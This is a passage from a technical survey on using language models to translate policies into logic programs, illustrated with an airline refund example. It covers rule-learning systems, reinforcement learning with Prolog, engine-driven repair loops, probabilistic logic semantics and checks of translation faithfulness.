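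Keeping the rules separate from the questions saves repeated translation and review. It also means the predicates already exist when a question arrives, so software can block any output that uses an unknown one. This would rule out Carl's `accepted_new_flight`, although the model could still pick the wrong predicate from the list.

Callewaert and colleagues tested the system on 115 questions in six subject areas. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.7% right alone and 91.8% with the engine. Phi 3.5, a model small enough to run on a laptop, got 39.5% alone and 80.3% when it only had to extract the details of each question. On most kinds of question, it extracted them about as well as Gemini. But on the 11 questions that required writing a new formula, Phi got 3 right and Gemini got 10. The difference is large, but 11 questions is a very small sample.

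### Controlled English for rules

Restricting how people write rules can make them easier to translate. KALM, a system from Stony Brook University, accepted only Attempto Controlled English. Its successor accepts "factual English", which covers most plain statements of fact. *Knowledge Authoring for Rules and Actions* (Wang, Fodor and Kifer, 2023) extended that successor to rules and to actions that change a situation.

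The system avoids duplicate predicates by matching sentences to frames, which are standard descriptions of situations with named roles. "Mary buys a car" and "Mary makes a purchase of a car" both produce a purchase with Mary as buyer and the car as goods. Before authors can write about a new subject, knowledge engineers have to build its frames and label some training sentences.

Rules must follow a much stricter form than facts:

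- Every rule reads "If …, then …".
- The conditions cannot contain "or", and the conclusion cannot contain "and".
- Each variable has a typed name such as `$passenger`, and the same name always refers to the same thing.
- Every variable in the conclusion must also appear in a condition.
- Authors write "not provable" when they want negation as failure.

The cancellation rule would read roughly as follows:

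> If the airline cancels $passenger's flight, and not provable $passenger accepts a rebooking, then the airline owes $passenger a refund.

Named variables make it much harder to give Carl a refund for Ana's delay. But the system did not support defeasible rules, so an author had to write each exception into the rule it limits, as here.

Wang and colleagues argue that people can easily learn these restrictions, and that writing rules in ordinary English would be more cumbersome and ambiguous. That is plausible, but they did not test it with outside users.

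On bAbI, the system averaged 99.3%, with perfect scores on 18 of the 20 tasks. For each task, people also supplied a few statements about what actions start or end, and sometimes extra rules. The system correctly converted every rule in a medical guideline for urinary infections in young children, but the researchers had first rewritten the guideline in factual English, and the score does not cover that step.

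The rewritten guideline appears to contain a copying mistake, which even a perfect converter would reproduce. For children who do not respond to treatment, one rule requires an ultrasound scan and another requires bladder imaging. For children who do respond, the bladder imaging rule appears twice and there is no ultrasound rule.

### Learning rules from answered examples

People often know the right answers in particular cases but haven't written down the rules. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM2LAS, a system that learns the rules from such answers. The language model Llama 3.3 turns each sentence of a story into a fact, and an answer set solver tries to answer a question about the story. If the answer is wrong, the program ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that would have given the right one.

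For example, Daniel goes to the kitchen and then the bedroom, but the solver wrongly places him in the kitchen. ILASP has to find rules that place him in the bedroom and not the kitchen. The language model specifies which predicates the rules may contain, so ILASP has a finite list of candidates to search. For stories about events, the system starts with general rules under which a state continues until something ends it.

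LLM2LAS solved 15 of the 20 bAbI tasks perfectly without human help, and learning took 40 seconds on average. Two more tasks needed human help. A hand-written rule for counting objects brought the counting task to 100%, and simplifying the search brought a task about positions to 97.8%.

Three tasks remained unsolved. One is about people giving things to each other, and the relation between giver, receiver and object allowed too many candidate rules. The other two depend on several ideas that the stories never state, for example, that someone who receives a gift then has it.

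For the refund policy, the examples would be past decisions. Suppose the airline paid Ana and Ben but not Carl. A rule granting refunds after a one-hour delay fits these decisions as well as the real three-hour limit does. If the airline had also refused Dana, who arrived exactly three hours late, a limit of three and a half hours would still fit. If a clerk had paid Carl by mistake, the learner would try to fit that decision too. The method therefore suits unwritten knowledge better than a policy whose text already gives the limit.

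### Scarce training data and learning by reward

As Grosof noted, language models have far fewer examples of logic than of ordinary code to learn from. Legal texts paired with correct logic are especially rare, because a specialist has to write each pair. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, call this scarcity a critical challenge. Callewaert and colleagues chose an extension of first-order logic partly because many textbooks and articles cover first-order logic itself.

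Reinforcement learning, which Proof-R1 uses, can get around the shortage. A model writes several programs for each problem, and an engine runs them. The simplest way to score the programs is to compare their output with the correct answer, which doesn't require a program written by a specialist. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, tried this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 1,750 school mathematics problems.

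The most accurate version solved 89.9% of 375 other problems, compared with at most 79.2% for a model trained to imitate reference programs. But only 1.6% of its programs passed a basic test of structure, which required each program to define at least one predicate of its own and include at least one arithmetic constraint. The model had done most of the reasoning in English and used Prolog only for the final calculation. The equivalent for Ana would be a program with the single line `refund(ana).` The engine would return "yes" and a derivation, but the derivation would be worthless because it would only repeat that line.

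Changing the instructions and the reward produced better programs. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem and stopped at the first program that returned a number:

| Instructions | What the reward covered | Correct answers | Programs that passed the structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the reasoning steps | Answer, syntax and format | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Declare every number as a named predicate | Answer, syntax and format | 66.9% | 94.7% |
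| Review the reasoning before writing code | Also structure and similarity to reference programs | 87.7% | 91.5% |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. The last row suggests that the trade-off is much smaller than they suggest, since that version lost only about two points of accuracy. However, the structure test is crude, and the same version scored just 26% on a separate measure of similarity to the reference programs. That reward also needed reference programs, so the shortage of data remained a problem.

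The most accurate setup scored 80.2% on the standard test set for these problems. Qwen's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.6%, so a larger model would have been the better choice for accuracy alone.

### Repair from the engine's error messages

If a program is missing a bracket or has an argument of the wrong type, the engine rejects it with an error message. Many systems send the program and the message back to the model, which tries again, usually for a limited number of rounds. This works well for syntax because the message describes the fault and often its location. The engine cannot detect that "three hours" should have been "more than three hours", because both versions are valid programs.

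Callewaert and colleagues added a check for contradictions. If no situation could satisfy all the rules, the engine returns a small set of statements that conflict, and the model revises them. The results below are for logic questions from the US law school admission test:

| Repair | Programs that ran | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
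| Syntax | 81.8% | 78.2% | 64.0% |
| Syntax and contradictions | 98.7% | 69.3% | 68.4% |

Repair raised overall accuracy, but programs that ran only after repair were less reliable than those that ran at the first attempt. By subtraction, about 61% of the programs that ran after syntax repair gave the right answer, compared with about 26% after contradiction repair, which is little better than guessing among five options. On easier tests, programs with repaired syntax were about as accurate as the others.

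Contradiction repair can go wrong because deleting a correct rule removes a conflict just as well as fixing an incorrect rule does. If sentences 1 and 2 of the refund policy are strict rules, they contradict each other in Carl's case. Deleting the rule for sentence 2 makes the program consistent, and Carl gets a refund.

*Know Your Limits* found a similar gap on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. After up to three rounds of repair, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs ran, but 25.5% of the results were still wrong. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 23.6% of the outputs remained unusable and 54.7% of the results were wrong. The two annotators disagreed on 19% of the questions, so some were hard for people too. *Know Your Limits* suggests that Claude produced runnable code because it had seen much more code for this solver in training. Finding the remaining errors requires checks that compare the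 program with the text.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Newer models have largely closed this gap on precisely stated puzzles. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 128 problems in English, including exam timetables, logic puzzles and DNA assembly. The model wrote answer set programs, ran them and could revise them any number of times within a time limit. It solved every problem in every run. On an earlier set of 200 problems, the best system had scored 58.5%, although that test rejected many correct programs because their text differed from the reference.

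Repairing errors took up less than a tenth of the model's activity. On harder problems, a larger share of its activity was testing whether individual rules worked as intended. In one run on a four-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its first attempts failed. It then tried the rules with one to three disks, confirmed that they worked, and returned to the full puzzle. Such testing can catch errors of meaning that an engine does not report.

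The puzzles suited the method because each one includes all its conditions, so the model can check a proposed solution against them. Szeider also built the problems with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. He supplied a long guide to the logic language and revised the guide over five rounds of testing beforehand, which probably made up for some of the missing training data.

*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) had nine models write complete sets of rules for answering questions about images and videos, again using a solver to test them. Three of the four strongest models reached 100% on CLEVR, a set of questions about simple shapes, and scores on GQA, which uses real photographs, ranged from 92.8% to 98.8%. Providing handwritten rules from other datasets as examples changed the accuracy of three of the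 strongest models by at most 3.4 points and lowered GPT-5's by 3 to 19 points. A lack of examples no longer seems to be the main obstacle for models this strong.

The evidence on legal text is less encouraging, though all of it predates the strongest current models. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules structured like the refund policy, in which a requirement applies unless B holds, but C can override B. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law. It then failed all 70 further attempts at the seven questions it had missed. By April, most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's version number had not changed.

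The models in this test answered directly without writing rules, so the test shows only that such chains were hard for them to apply. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a rule-based alternative. Its engine matched the expected answer in all 225 scenarios across four subject areas, but those answers came from the benchmark's own formal rules. The match shows that the engine applied the rules consistently, but it is little evidence of how well a model can write them.

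Nguyen and colleagues studied the translation of text into rules and facts, using articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One AI agent drafted a scenario, rules and facts, and four others scored the draft for realism, form, logic and legal accuracy. The drafting agent revised its work until the average score passed 70 out of 100, and then people reviewed it. Nguyen and colleagues report no overall error rate in their main results, but the drafts were most reliable when a provision had explicit triggers. They were weaker on rights without exceptions, on narrow exceptions, and on duties that someone breaks by doing nothing.

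The agents also confused procedures with rights. Suppose the airline's policy added that passengers claim refunds by sending in a form. A translator might make sending the form a condition of the refund rule. Ana has not sent it yet, so the engine would conclude that the airline owes her nothing.

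## What a shared formal semantics adds

Ana's question passes through several programs, which may treat it differently. An extractor may output "Ana accepted a rebooking" with a probability of 0.9, but the engine can only store the fact or leave it out. The model that writes the reply may then use "probably" or "certainly", and nothing determines which is right. A shared formal semantics would give a single account of meaning and consequence for the rules, the facts a model supplies, any uncertainty about those facts, the query and the answer.

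### Two languages and an entailment relation

Grosof and colleagues define a knowledge representation as a triple:

1. a formal language of assertions, in which authors write the premises;
2. a formal language of conclusions, which contains everything the system could conclude;
3. an entailment relation, which fixes the conclusions that follow from each set of assertions.

The two languages can differ. In the plain refund program, an author can write "not rebooked(X)" as a condition, but the program's conclusions are all simple statements such as `refund(ana)`. The ErgoAI version can also conclude that the airline does not owe Carl a refund.

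The triple includes no algorithm. An engine is one way of computing the entailment relation, and if its output departs from that relation, the engine has a bug. Without such a relation, a rule's meaning is defined only by what the engine does with it. Grosof and colleagues note that this was true even of part of the Rule Interchange Format, a web standard for exchanging rules between systems. Its dialect for production rules, which trigger actions, had no model-based semantics.

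The semantics can also cover the extractor only if the assertions include probabilities, the conclusions include statements such as "the probability of a refund is at least 0.7", and the entailment relation connects the two.

Comparing systems requires a shared definition of what formulas mean as well as a common notation. *ULLER* (2024) presents one logical language for systems that combine neural networks with reasoning, and gives it both probabilistic and fuzzy meanings so that researchers can compare these systems. In fuzzy logic, a number measures how true a statement is, not how likely it is. *NeSyCat* (2026) objects that ULLER relies on separate classical, probabilistic and fuzzy definitions of truth. It also identifies errors in the probabilistic definition, such as using infinite products without discussing whether they converge. It proposes a single definition based on category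 theory, a branch of mathematics that describes what different structures have in common.

### What it would make possible

With a shared formal semantics, different authors could combine their rules. In an example from Grosof and colleagues, a supplier offers goods at $60 a unit, with 10% off orders of more than 100 units. The buyer proposes a further 5% off orders of more than 300. Each new rule takes precedence over the earlier ones. If both companies' software gives "takes precedence" the same meaning, they can merge the rules and compute the same price. The companies also need a shared vocabulary, because the semantics fixes the meanings only of logical words such as "if", "not" and "overrides". If the supplier counts boxes and the buyer counts single items, the merged program will still run but give the wrong price.

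A program can move to another engine and keep its answers if both engines compute the same entailment relation. Programs without negation are easy to move. Grosof and colleagues cite a theorem that such a program entails exactly the same simple facts as its counterpart in first-order logic. The program about Ana's two insurers is harder to move, because the well-founded and stable model semantics differ on whether she gets her money.

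Software could also test whether two translations are equivalent. Suppose one translator writes "H > 3" in the lateness rule and another writes "H >= 3". Both programs give the right answers for Ana, Ben and Carl, but they give different answers for Dana, whose delay is exactly three hours. A common entailment relation defines precisely what follows from each program, so software can search for facts on which the two differ. Equivalence would not prove that either translation is correct, because both could contain the same mistake.

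An auditor could check a derivation with software from a different developer. Ana's derivation is simple to check because each step cites a rule and the facts it uses. Ben's refund also depends on "not rebooked(ben)", which holds only because nothing in the program supports a rebooking, so the checker needs the whole program as well as the derivation. The engine can help by listing the statements it treated as false. Under the well-founded semantics, the checker then confirms that they form an unfounded set.

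Finally, developers could prove properties of the whole system. They can already prove properties of the rules alone, for example that no passenger who accepted a rebooking and arrived on time gets a refund. A proof about the answers Ana and Carl receive also has to account for the extractor's errors, which requires the extractor's output to have a meaning that the engine can use.

### Three facts at 0.9

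Suppose the airline limits the lateness rule to passengers whose flights it cancelled, so people who changed flights by choice no longer qualify. The rule now needs three facts about Ana: the airline cancelled her flight, she accepted a rebooking, and she arrived more than three hours late. An extractor reads her email and gives each fact a probability of 0.9.

If the three facts are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It is 0.7 if no two can be false together, because the probability that at least one is false is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. It is 0.9 if they are always true or false together.

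An engine that accepts only definite facts might round each 0.9 up to "true". It would then validly derive that the airline owes Ana a refund, without reporting any uncertainty. The problem grows with the number of facts. With ten independent facts at 0.9, the probability that all are true is only about 0.35, but the engine still outputs "yes".

Fuzzy logics combine such numbers with a fixed operation. Three standard ways of computing "and" give 0.7, 0.729 and 0.9 here, the same figures as before. However, a fuzzy 0.9 might mean that "late" describes Ana's arrival quite well, rather than that there is a 90% chance she arrived late, and an auditor who sees only "0.9" can't tell which is meant.

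### Probabilities over possible worlds

Probabilistic logic programming gives the extractor's numbers a precise meaning. In ProbLog, a probabilistic extension of Prolog, a programmer can write a probability in front of a fact. With rules written as before, Ana's case becomes:

```
0.9 :: cancelled(ana).
0.9 :: rebooked(ana).
0.9 :: late(ana).

refund(X) if cancelled(X) and not rebooked(X).
refund(X) if cancelled(X) and rebooked(X) and late(X).
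```

Each of the three facts may be true or false, which gives eight possible worlds. A world's probability is the product of p for every fact that is true in it and 1 − p for every fact that is false. The rules then determine what else is true in that world. The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds, a sum that *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2024) writes as

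P(q) = Σ P(w), over all worlds w in which q is true.

The eight worlds fall into four groups:

| What happened | Probability | Refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled, rebooked, late | 0.729 | Yes, by the lateness rule |
| Cancelled, rebooked, not late | 0.081 | No |
| Cancelled, not rebooked | 0.090 | Yes, by the cancellation rule |
| Not cancelled | 0.100 | No |

The probability of a refund is therefore 0.729 + 0.090 = 0.819. It is higher than 0.729 because Ana may still be due a refund if the extractor was wrong about the rebooking. A program that treated the two rules as independent would get 0.753, which is wrong because they can never both apply.

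DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probabilities. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the smallest extension of ProbLog that could bring in neural networks. The rest of the program keeps ProbLog's semantics, the well-founded semantics within each world.

Their main example adds handwritten digits. A network outputs ten probabilities for each of two images, one for each digit. An ordinary rule defines the sum. To find the probability that the sum is 8, the program adds the probabilities of the nine pairs that make 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Training uses only the correct sum for each pair of images and adjusts the network to make that sum more probable. The network thus learns to recognise single digits without labels for them, and the program can then add longer numbers without more training.

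An airline could in principle train an extractor in the same way, from old emails and the refund decisions that followed, but correct decisions would not guarantee correct facts. Ben gets a refund because he was not rebooked, and Ana gets one because she was rebooked and arrived late. An extractor that confused their situations would still produce the right decisions, so training would not correct the error, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The derivations would be wrong, and Ben would receive a letter attributing his refund to a delay he never had.

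*Scallop* (2023) describes a more flexible language, in which every fact carries a tag. A provenance is a set of tags together with the operations that combine them. With one provenance the program reasons in true-or-false terms, and with another it computes probabilities. A third kind makes the result differentiable, so that training can adjust a network through the rules. Users can also add their own. The same rules applied to Ana's three facts can give 0.729 under a provenance that multiplies the tags and 0.9 under one that takes the smallest. The provenance is therefore part of the semantics, and a record of the answer has to include it.

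### Calibration and independence

The figure of 0.819 is only as reliable as the three 0.9s used to calculate it. An extractor is calibrated if nine in ten of the facts to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are true. *DeepProbLog* (2018) requires a network's output to be normalised, meaning that the probabilities of the alternatives add up to 1. This is a much weaker requirement than calibration, because a network could give the wrong digit a probability of 0.99 every time and still be normalised.

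A prospective applicant to CLARA, DARPA's programme for combining learning with reasoning, raised this problem, pointing out that probabilistic reasoning can give guarantees only if the learned components are well calibrated. DARPA replied that it wanted inferences to carry information about their probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. Suppose tests show that facts the extractor scores at 0.9 have a true probability between 0.8 and 0.95. If the three facts are independent, the probability that all are true lies between 0.512 and 0.857. If nothing is known about their dependence, the range is 0.4 to 0.95. Such a range reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure 0.729, but it may be too wide to settle a claim.

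The applicant also asked how probable something has to be before anyone acts on it, and DARPA's reply gave no threshold. For the airline, the threshold depends on how the cost of paying a refund it doesn't owe compares with the cost of refusing one it owes, which the semantics can't supply.

Independence is a separate assumption, and it often fails when all the facts come from one email. Suppose the only real doubt is whether the extractor matched the email to the right booking. Then all three facts are true together or false together, and the probability that all are true is 0.9. A programmer can express this with a shared cause:

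```
0.9 :: right_email(ana).

cancelled(ana) if right_email(ana).
rebooked(ana) if right_email(ana).
late(ana) if right_email(ana).
```

Assuming independence can also distort training. Suppose Ana's email shows that she took either the morning or the evening flight, but not which. A network gives the two flights separate probabilities p and q, and the rules require that exactly one is true. If the two are treated as independent, the probability of meeting the requirement is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This is 0.5 when p and q are both 0.5, and it reaches 1 only when one of them is 1 and the other is 0. Training on the requirement therefore pushes the network towards complete confidence in one flight, although the email contains no evidence for one over the other.

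Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove more generally that networks with independent outputs become overconfident and cannot represent uncertainty between several valid options. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute that independence is to blame and attribute the bias to improper use of the methods. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats independence as a modelling choice, since DeepProbLog's rules can express dependence through shared causes, but accepts that the 2024 results hold wherever a designer makes the predictions independent. In Ana's case, the network can instead make one choice between the two flights, with 0.5 for each, but someone still has to notice the dependence and write it into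 the program.

### A model's judgements inside the logic

A language model can also contradict itself, supporting a statement when asked for evidence in its favour and rejecting it when asked for evidence against. DeepProbLog cannot represent this contradiction, because every statement is either true or false in each possible world. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic that can represent it.

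In a formal semantics, an interpretation function assigns a truth value to each simple statement. The logic then works out the values of longer statements built with "and", "or" and "not". Logicians usually leave the interpretation function open, and Allen and colleagues fill it with a language model. For each simple statement, the system asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. It repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The two results give four values:

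| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both, or a "glut" |
| No | No | Neither, or a "gap" |

In one of their examples, the model can neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers count. (There is also a third result for each question, for replies that fail to give a usable answer, but it never occurred in their tests.)

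In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so a single glut would make the system useless. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. If the model both verifies and refutes a claim about aspirin, the system can still reason about ibuprofen.

The logic's proof procedure provably remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The proof of this depends on storing the model's first result for each statement and reusing it. The stored results then form an ordinary interpretation of the logic, and the logic was already sound and complete for all such interpretations.

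The theorem is correct, but it guarantees less than the title may suggest. Soundness covers every interpretation, including those in which the model is wrong about everything, so it does not show that the model's judgements are true. The theorem would still hold if a coin toss replaced the model, as long as the system stored the results. Completeness does not mean that the procedure can answer every question. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong judgement of "true" or "false" leads to wrong conclusions, just as a wrong fact does in any other knowledge base.

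Unlike the original procedure, the software also queries the model about simple statements while it builds a proof, and adds the results as further assertions. Conclusions that use these assertions therefore hold only relative to the stored judgements, which an auditor would need to see.

Allen and colleagues tested the judgements themselves on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half the answers in each set were correct. They used three large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three smaller ones. The comparison method asked the model once whether the answer was right. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, and coverage is the share of pairs on which the system reached a definite verdict:

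| Test and models | Macro F1, two questions | Coverage, two questions | Macro F1, one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| GPQA, small | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA, large | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA, small | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 |

Asking both questions raised macro F1 by 0.062 on average, but the system abstained on nearly half the pairs. It also used about twice as much text and took nearly three times as long. The comparison method had to judge every pair, including the hard ones, so the gain does not show that asking two questions is better than other ways of deciding when to abstain. Even on the pairs it judged, the system was far from reliable, since random guessing would score about 0.5, though newer models would probably do better.

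The pattern of abstentions varied greatly between models. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, the GPT models produced gluts for 59% of the pairs and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced gluts for about 20% and gaps for about 30%. The same statement can therefore change from "both" to "neither" when a developer switches models. Stored results prevent such changes within a single run, but they can still affect a comparison between last year's answers and this year's.

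A second test used a small knowledge base about medicines, with 28 rules and 200 facts. The researchers had planted errors in it, such as a rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The system derived 712 conclusions and had GPT-4o judge each one. It found 92 conflicts between the rules and the model, including those over all 25 conclusions that an opioid was not addictive. The rest of the reasoning continued normally. Deriving the conclusions took 0.006 seconds, while the 4,272 calls to the model took almost eight minutes.

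This is a promising way to find mistakes in rules about well-known subjects. It would help little in Ana's case, because a language model's general knowledge doesn't include whether she accepted a rebooking. Allen and colleagues give the similar example of "compound7", a meaningless label for which the model produces a gap. The airline's rules also partly create the facts they describe. If its policy is unusually generous, a model may "refute" a refund that the airline owes.

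### The complaint that current tools are ad hoc

Most developers connect a language model and a reasoning program without any shared semantics. Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, criticises the usual design, in which the two run in turn and exchange data. Nothing guarantees that the language model interprets a formula the same way the engine does. The model may treat a lack of evidence as a denial, as in the retelling of Carl's derivation.

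Bembenek also criticises loops in which the model proposes a solution, a checker rejects it, and the model tries again. Many automated reasoning programs have a similar loop, but their guessing component never repeats a rejected guess. A language model may keep proposing the same wrong solution forever despite the feedback, even when there are only a few possibilities. Limiting the number of rounds stops the loop but does not guarantee a solution.

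Bembenek's remedy is the neurosymbolic transition system. The developer writes an ordinary symbolic program, and the language model only suggests which permitted step to try next. The system records the exact state of the reasoning alongside an informal record, such as a text, that the model uses to make suggestions. For Ana, the model might suggest the lateness rule and sketch a derivation, and the engine would try that rule first. If the suggestion failed, the engine would add the failure to the informal record, get a new suggestion and keep searching.

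The model can't add a step the rules forbid, so bad advice from it slows the search but never makes a derivation invalid. If the original program always stops within k steps, so does the combined one. If the search is fair, meaning it eventually tries every possible derivation, it will find an answer whenever a finite derivation exists.

The design is attractive for tasks with enormous numbers of possible steps, such as proving that software is correct. The evidence for it is still thin. Bembenek's position paper reports one small test, in which ChatGPT produced valid derivations for a set of rules about data types in programs. The design is less useful for refund systems, because an engine can search the airline's three rules instantly without advice. These systems most need help with translating the policy, and the design takes that translation as given.

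DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) similarly describes assurance as typically weak in systems with tacked-on reasoning. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) calls for assurance through automated proofs "in logic that provides shared meaning", and uses DeepProbLog as an example of how learning and reasoning can be combined. An amendment (DARPA, 2026) set the expected start of the two-year programme for 22 June 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the approach works on a large scale.

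### The cost of a common logic

One objection to a shared semantics is that a single logic can't be both expressive enough for every component and fast enough to use. First-order logic, for example, is very expressive, but no program can decide every query in it. Grosof and colleagues therefore prefer logic programs, which gain speed by giving up some inferences. In particular, "A or B" follows from a logic program only if A follows or B follows.

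Suppose the airline's records show that Ana took either the morning or the evening flight, and that both arrived four hours late. In first-order logic, it follows that she arrived late, because she did so in either case. A logic program of this kind can't record "either the morning or the evening flight" as a conclusion without choosing one, so it doesn't infer that she arrived late.

A rule language can still have many features under this restriction, since Kifer and Swift fitted all of ErgoAI's features into the weaker well-founded semantics. An airline might, however, want stable models for scheduling crews.

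The components do not all need to use the same logic, however. Each could keep its own, with a translation into a common logic that adds no false conclusions but may lose some true ones. Grosof and colleagues describe such translations into Rulelog, the language behind ErgoAI. Losing some true conclusions is a sensible compromise for programs without negation. With negation as failure, however, if the translation lost the conclusion that Carl accepted a rebooking, the program would assume he had not and wrongly give him a refund. A safe translation would have to mark whatever it might have lost as undefined, as restraint does.

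Adding probabilities can increase the computation much more. With three uncertain facts there are 8 possible worlds, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Software can usually avoid listing them all, but no known method keeps the time polynomial in every case. In an example from Grosof's slides with 600 logical formulas, a table with a probability for every combination would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the formulas can be split into 60 groups of ten, 60 tables of 2¹⁰ entries are enough, or 61,440 entries in all, provided the groups really are independent of each other.

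CLARA's teams have to answer queries in polynomial time in the first phase, and in the second they also have to train their systems in polynomial time. Another applicant asked what happens when nobody knows the groups in advance. DARPA replied that it expects learning the groups to be one of the technical challenges, but that this need not make the problem intractable again.

Refund decisions need not take much extra work. An airline that wants only a cautious lower limit can add up the error rates of the facts in a derivation. If three facts are each wrong at most 10% of the time, all three are correct at least 70% of the time, whether or not their errors are independent. The calculation takes at most three additions and is easy to audit. The limit is sometimes too pessimistic, since the full program guarantees Ana at least 0.8 from the same figures, but it is much better than reporting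 certainty. If a derivation uses "not rebooked(ben)", the airline also has to count the chance that a rebooking record is missing.

### What the formulas leave open

A semantics for formulas does not determine what an English sentence means. In the supplier's contract, the buyer asked for "a further discount of 5%" on large orders. For an order of 400 units that meets all the conditions, the phrase has at least three possible translations:

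| Reading | Price per unit |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points more, so 15% off $60 | $51.00 |
| 5% off the price after the first discount, $54 | $51.30 |
| 5% off $60, replacing the first discount because the new rule takes precedence | $57.00 |

Each translation has an exact meaning, so any correct engine will compute the same price from it. The first two are both reasonable, and their prices for the order differ by $120. The third is probably not what the buyer intended, but the logic alone gives no reason to reject it.

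The same gap affects the facts. An extractor may give `rebooked(ana)` a probability of 0.9 because Ana changed flights, when the rule's author used `rebooked` to mean that the passenger agreed to the change. The 0.9 may be well calibrated for the first meaning, and the engine will combine it correctly with its other facts and rules, but the resulting refund probability will be for a different policy from the airline's.

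## Checking that a translation is faithful to the text

Small error rates add up over a policy. If a translator gets each of 12 sentences right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 12 are right with probability 0.99¹², or 88.6%. At 0.95 per sentence, the probability is 54%. For a program with 500 rules, like the one for the British Nationality Act, 0.99 per rule leaves less than a 1% chance that every rule is right. A wrong rule affects only the questions that depend on it, so a mistake about baggage would not change Ana's refund, but nobody knows in advance which rule is wrong.

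*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked 275 entries in FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles whose formulas researchers often use as an answer key. Some entries are single sentences, and others are stories of about six sentences, which count as correct only if every sentence is translated correctly. The formulas were wrong in 42.5% of the entries, although the paper estimates that about 82% of the individual sentences were translated correctly. Correcting the answer key raised the measured accuracy of one model, Gemma 4 31B, from 51% to 74%.

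An airline has no formal version of its own policy that is known to be correct, and no program can compare a formula directly with what a sentence means. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) concludes that a fully formal, automatic check of this kind "appears impossible even in principle", because the meaning of ordinary language is informal. Every practical check compares the formula with a substitute for that meaning, such as another model's assessment, a second translation or a list of expected answers.

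### Sentences with more than one correct formula

The sentence "Every student read a book" has two correct translations. In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

- ∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x))): each student read some book, perhaps a different one.
- ∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x))): there is one book that all the students read.

If Tom read only *Emma* and Sue read only *Dracula*, the first formula is true and the second is false. A check that uses only one of these formulas as its reference will reject a translation that uses the other. Policies can be ambiguous in the same way. "A manager must approve every refund" may require one manager to approve all refunds, or allow different managers to approve different refunds.

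Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous if people could defend two non-equivalent formulas as translations of it. By that test, 17.8% of the FOLIO entries were ambiguous, as were 51 of 100 sentences from MALLS, a GPT-4-generated collection. Many of the problems came from small words, such as "either … or", which may or may not allow both, and "if", which sometimes means "if and only if". Sentence 1 of the refund policy has the second problem because it leaves open whether cancellation is the only ground for a refund. A rule engine with negation as failure denies a refund whenever no rule grants one, so it applies the "only if" reading even though nobody chose it.

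Unstated assumptions also make it unclear what a faithful formula should contain. In an example from *Know Your Limits*, a contract limits the use of confidential information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". Readers may infer that the recipient can use the information only for purposes stated in the contract, but this inference assumes that the contract states the purpose of disclosure. When the researchers relabelled a set of contract questions by strict logic, the most common change by far was from "follows" to "neither follows nor contradicts" (71 cases). Adding the missing assumption to the formula goes beyond the text, but leaving it out may block a conclusion that both parties would accept.

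### A second model as judge

The easiest check is to ask another language model whether the formula matches the sentence. This finds crude errors more reliably than subtle ones.

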